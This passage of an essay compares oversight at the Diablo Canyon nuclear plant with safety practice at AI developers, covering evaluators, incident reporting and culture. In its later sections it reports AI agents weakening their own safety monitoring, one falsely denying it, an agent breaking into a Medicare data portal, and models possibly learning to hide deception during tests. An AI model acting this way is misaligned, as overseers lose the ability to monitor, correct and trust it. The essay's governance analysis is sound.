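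The NRC's staff replied in their *Assessment of the Office of Inspector General Event Inquiry* that the insulation had hidden the corrosion and that the system could still do its job. The danger was therefore small, but the plant's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors, who were supposed to back each other up, had both overlooked the same fault.

A dispute over earthquakes showed that an NRC inspector can do little without the agency's support. After a fault was discovered just offshore in 2008, the inspector Michael Peck argued that PG&E should analyze it by the stricter method in the plant's original design rules. Lyman, a longtime critic of the NRC's safety standards, says the agency's managers overruled Peck.

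The plant's recent record is good. NRC (2026) reports that it operated safely in 2025 and remains under the normal level of oversight. *Current Status*, by the senior resident inspector, Hayes, lists six findings for the year, all of very low safety significance. In April 2026 the NRC renewed both reactors' licences for 20 years, though running them for the full term still required the state's approval. None of this shows whether the review groups still compete to find errors, because inspectors grade a plant's performance and do not repeat the Berkeley fieldwork.

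The worry about a new generation of staff also includes whether the plant can keep qualified people. The American Nuclear Society's *Extending Operations of Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2026), an August letter urging California to keep the plant open until 2045, passes on PG&E's warning that extending the plant's life a few years at a time makes this harder.

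## How far does the case carry over to AI developers?

AI researchers have borrowed from the study of high-reliability organizations (HROs) since at least 2018, but they have made very little use of Schulman's article. Critch and Krueger (2020) cite it in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. In one passage, they recommend learning from organizations with strong records in hazardous industries. They list Schulman's article there among studies of aircraft carriers, although it is about a nuclear plant, and do not mention its findings. They make more use of La Porte and Thomas, whose definition of an HRO they adopt.

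Critch and Krueger hope that HRO theories might someday become quantitative principles for groups of people who share control of a powerful AI system. Schulman's argument seems hard to turn into such principles, because it is based on months of watching departments bargain.

### How the research reached AI writers

Most AI writers have learned of the Berkeley research second or third hand. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argued that in high-risk uses an AI system and the people around it must together function as an HRO. He took his list of HRO attributes from Weick and colleagues. In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), he credited La Porte, Rochlin and Roberts with the original studies and said he learned of them from *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons.

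Later texts also rely mainly on Weick. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses his work to answer Perrow, arguing that HROs can leave decisions to people on the spot while keeping policy and culture centralized. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adapts "preoccupation with failure" into a norm for researchers. The LessWrong forum post "High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies" reproduces a summary of Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected*.

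Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list organizational failings as one of four main sources of catastrophic AI risk. The *Organizational Risks* section of Hendrycks's textbook suggests that developers copy how HROs prepare for surprises. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) cites a 2008 book that Schulman wrote with Emery Roe, but it applies HRO principles to AI agents rather than the companies that build them.

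Diablo Canyon was one of the Berkeley project's main cases, so a general reference to HRO research draws partly on it. But people writing about AI have mostly repeated Weick's list of good habits without the details that complicate it. A developer who reads only the list will not learn that the plant had 4,500 procedures, that a federal inspector could delay a restart, or that Bourrier found two reliable plants doing the same jobs in nearly opposite ways.

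The article has not entered the discussion of AI, even among people close to Schulman. Chris Ansell directs Berkeley's Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, with which Schulman is affiliated. Ansell's *The AI Two-Step* calls for studying how AI interacts with the organizations around it, but does not cite the article. It does draw a related distinction between bureaucracies that use technology to limit what employees contribute and those that use it to help employees do more.

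### Known failures and a settled design

In Schulman's later account, an HRO has to know which errors to prevent first. Reactor engineers know many of them because they understand how a core overheats and which systems are supposed to stop it. AI developers can name events they dread, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, but they know much less about the steps that would lead to some of them.

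In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026). Diablo Canyon's staff also admitted they had not worked out every way their plant could fail, but they seldom had to investigate equipment whose basic workings nobody understood.

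In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. In it, a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tire at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. The corroded feedwater pipe at Diablo Canyon was a hidden failure.

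AI developers may also make deception harder to detect when they try to train it away, whereas inspecting a nuclear plant for corrosion doesn't make the corrosion harder to detect. Developers test models in simulated situations where a model could gain by deceiving them. If they then train the model to pass these tests, they may teach it to recognize tests and conceal its behavior.

This makes conceptual slack, the habit of keeping several explanations of a problem open, more valuable to a developer than to a power plant, but also harder to use. When mechanics and engineers at a plant disagree about a pump, they can usually open it and find out who was right. Researchers who disagree about why a model gave a deceptive answer may have no comparable test, and a deadline may force them to choose an explanation before they know which is right.

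Diablo Canyon's staff could also keep learning about the same two reactors for decades. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, and a lesson from one may not hold for the next. The former ExxonMobil engineer points out that risk assessors in older industries usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed causal models of their equipment. AI developers instead have benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do.

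*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, gives an example of the danger of relying on an older system's record. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem added to its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. But the subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft. Boeing did not explain these differences to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

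Diablo Canyon's staff had known one another for years, and the aircraft carriers' newer crews at least had simple, stable procedures. A young AI company may have neither advantage, and the Berkeley project did not include an organization that lacked both.

Schulman also observed people running and repairing a finished design. Inventing a new design is a different job, and companies that develop computer chips or driverless cars may be better models for it because they have to find serious faults before release. But some work at an AI developer resembles running a plant. Staff must protect the files that make up a trained model, control who can change the monitoring software, and decide what to do when an alarm goes off. Schulman's findings are most likely to be useful for these tasks because they recur with every model.

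### The cost of stopping

PG&E lost revenue when it shut down a reactor, but no rival could use the time to build a better reactor and take its customers. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers and investors to a company that does not. This loss is also harder to estimate than PG&E's, so an AI developer's safety team will find it harder to show that its work pays for itself than Diablo Canyon's reviewers would have.

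Kroll and colleagues say that nuclear power, aviation and finance changed when companies recognized that their survival depended on safe practices. They find that technology companies recognize this unevenly at best. They argue that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, outside forces such as regulation have to make the company act.

They also point out that leading AI experts are scarce enough to choose their employers, and that some leave companies they think do not take safety seriously. Diablo Canyon's managers probably felt less of this pressure. Being able to leave gives the experts influence, but frequent moves also break up the kind of long working relationships that informal adjustment at the plant depended on.

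### Outside inspectors at AI companies

AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders examine their work much more closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a trial it ran in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited step-by-step reasoning.

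METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers the danger of its models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic supplied this material, whereas an NRC inspector at Diablo Canyon could walk through the plant and look for problems that nobody had mentioned.

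Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) went further and announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Access | Publication | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NRC residents at Diablo Canyon** | Permanent office at the plant | Report through the NRC | Can hold up restarts and repairs; the NRC can impose fines or a shutdown |
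| **METR staff at Anthropic** | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | No legal power |
| **Embedded assessors at OpenAI** | Within an agreed scope | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No legal power |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair for access but not for authority, since a regulator can order a bank to change. Engineers at Diablo Canyon took an NRC resident's hints seriously partly because the resident could delay a restart. METR can publish a critical report, which may embarrass Anthropic or alarm its customers, but Anthropic can still go ahead.

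METR has one advantage over a resident inspector, in that its staff can publish an unwelcome conclusion without a government agency's approval. The NRC's managers could overrule Michael Peck when he questioned Diablo Canyon's earthquake analysis. But Anthropic offered this access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it, whereas PG&E could not remove the NRC's inspectors.

Under a broader arrangement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due a month later, so the companies might have to choose auditors before knowing what the auditors would check.

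Those standards could also cover whether people in a company actively look for hidden weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors judge this as well as whether the company has safety policies. Someone who works in the building every day can see it much more easily than an auditor on a short visit. The Berkeley researchers similarly learned more from watching people work than from interviews and surveys. METR's staff at Anthropic may therefore be better placed than the auditors to make this judgment.

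### Reporting one's own mistakes

Diablo Canyon had a strong reason to report its own faults, because the NRC's penalty could be much larger if inspectors found them first. An AI developer that publishes its own failures does something similar, but it has much less reason to fear that an inspector will find the ones it leaves out.

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). Other developers can learn from these disclosures, much as nuclear plants learn from one another's reports. But outsiders cannot tell whether the 19 cases are nearly all of the serious ones or a small part of them.

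A breach in Australia shows the delay that can result when a company decides when to disclose an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

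Diablo Canyon, by contrast, had a 72-hour deadline for the most serious faults. The comparison with Australia is rough, because a company may take time to discover what its agent has done. Still, the plant's staff knew in advance whom to tell and how long they had.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI governance researchers have borrowed from nuclear regulation, includes a proposal that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. This would stop a company from changing the definition after an embarrassing event. To reproduce what worked at Diablo Canyon, a regulator would also need some chance of discovering unreported incidents and the power to punish a company for hiding them.

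### Can anyone write the specification?

Some people in AI think developers should adopt the methods of older engineering fields. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter in 2021 that "we'll get there" if they do, and called rejecting those methods one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made. In 2022 he proposed hundreds of pages of documentation on how an AI system should behave in different uses and how much error would be acceptable.

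In February 2026, a physicist who now works on AI safety replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He says they first establish exactly what a device must do and what conditions it will meet. They then model in detail how it works, from the tolerances of its parts to its overall performance. Finally, they run tests that produce large amounts of data and look for any mismatch with the model that might reveal something they overlooked.

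The physicist argues that nobody can take the first step for artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. Engineers can specify how often a sensor must report a measurement and how much noise they will accept. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a similar specification for building Amazon in 1994, because much of the business did not yet exist. An AGI would be valuable because it could work out what to do when its makers could not.

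He argues that it is not enough for developers to specify what the system must not do, because a capable system could find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. If developers knew how to make it respect the spirit of the list, he adds, they would not need a long one. He still considers the engineering methods the bare minimum for getting a new system to work the first time in a new situation, and says that AI companies are nowhere close to being able to apply them.

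One commenter mostly agreed but noted that the argument may seem counterintuitive, because companies already write long specifications for current models and keep extending them. Another was less convinced and suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of attack 99.99 percent of the time. The physicist compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain, because a model can be reliable under familiar conditions but fail when they change.

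Another comment recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose criticisms of HRO research appear earlier. Leveson starts with the losses a system must never cause and works back to the conditions in which they could happen, so she does not need a complete description of good behavior. Schulman similarly describes organizations that identify the errors they must prevent. Leveson's method avoids part of the physicist's objection, but developers still have to recognize the dangerous conditions in advance, which they are not yet good at.

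Schulman's study has limited bearing on this dispute because it is about organizations, not machine design. Diablo Canyon's staff often had to decide what to do when a procedure was wrong or did not cover the damage in front of them. The lack of a complete specification is therefore a weaker objection to borrowing from Schulman than to Achiam's proposal. But the staff improvised around a reactor that engineers understood well, and the study gives no reason to think that good teamwork could make up for not understanding it.

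The former ExxonMobil engineer has a more basic objection, that a mature industry would not start such a project at all. He says the largest risk his industry routinely accepts from a single source is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. He acknowledges that this compares an annual risk from one source with the total risk from a whole field, and that the survey figures are opinions not based on failure data. But even an error of several hundredfold would not close the gap.

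He also complains that no major AI company had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. Anthropic's risk reports now set out arguments that outsiders can examine, as METR (2026) did in its May review. Diablo Canyon needed a licence from its regulator, the NRC, before it could start up, and Schulman observed the plant only after the NRC had granted it. His study is therefore more useful to a company deciding how to run a dangerous system than to one deciding whether to build it.

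### Installing a culture

A developer might accept all these differences and still copy the plant's habits, such as regularly reviewing near misses and rewarding people who admit mistakes. Kroll and colleagues support many such practices, but they warn against treating them as components a company can install. For example, a team might imagine before a launch that the project has failed and list possible reasons. If managers then assume the exercise has dealt with the risks, it can make the company less careful.

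Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, likewise argue that a company can comply fully with every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. They base this on three failures: the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. Failures alone cannot show how often the same processes prevented an accident, but these are enough to show that compliance does not guarantee safety.

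Kroll and colleagues say that dissenters need protection and a real ability to affect decisions. Some engineers repeatedly warned that launching *Challenger* in cold weather was dangerous, and managers launched it anyway. An AI company could test its culture by asking whether a junior employee could stop a training run, as a radiation protection technician at Diablo Canyon could stop refuelling, and what would happen to the employee if the alarm turned out to be false.

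The bargaining Schulman described resembles site reliability engineering, a method many technology companies already use to keep large online services running. Engineers and managers agree beforehand on an "error budget", the amount of downtime or other failure they will accept. If a service exceeds its budget, the reliability engineers can delay new features. Senior managers can often overrule them, but then have to explain the decision in a written review.

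The standard textbook says the budget takes the politics out of negotiations between the two groups, but Kroll and colleagues say it moves the politics to an earlier stage and makes them formal. The frozen outage schedule at Bourrier's plant A1 did much the same. An AI developer could use a similar agreement to decide which test results would delay a release, before anyone had a launch date to defend. The agreement would be harder to enforce than a limit on downtime, because a company can measure how long a website was unavailable but may not know how close a model came to causing serious harm.
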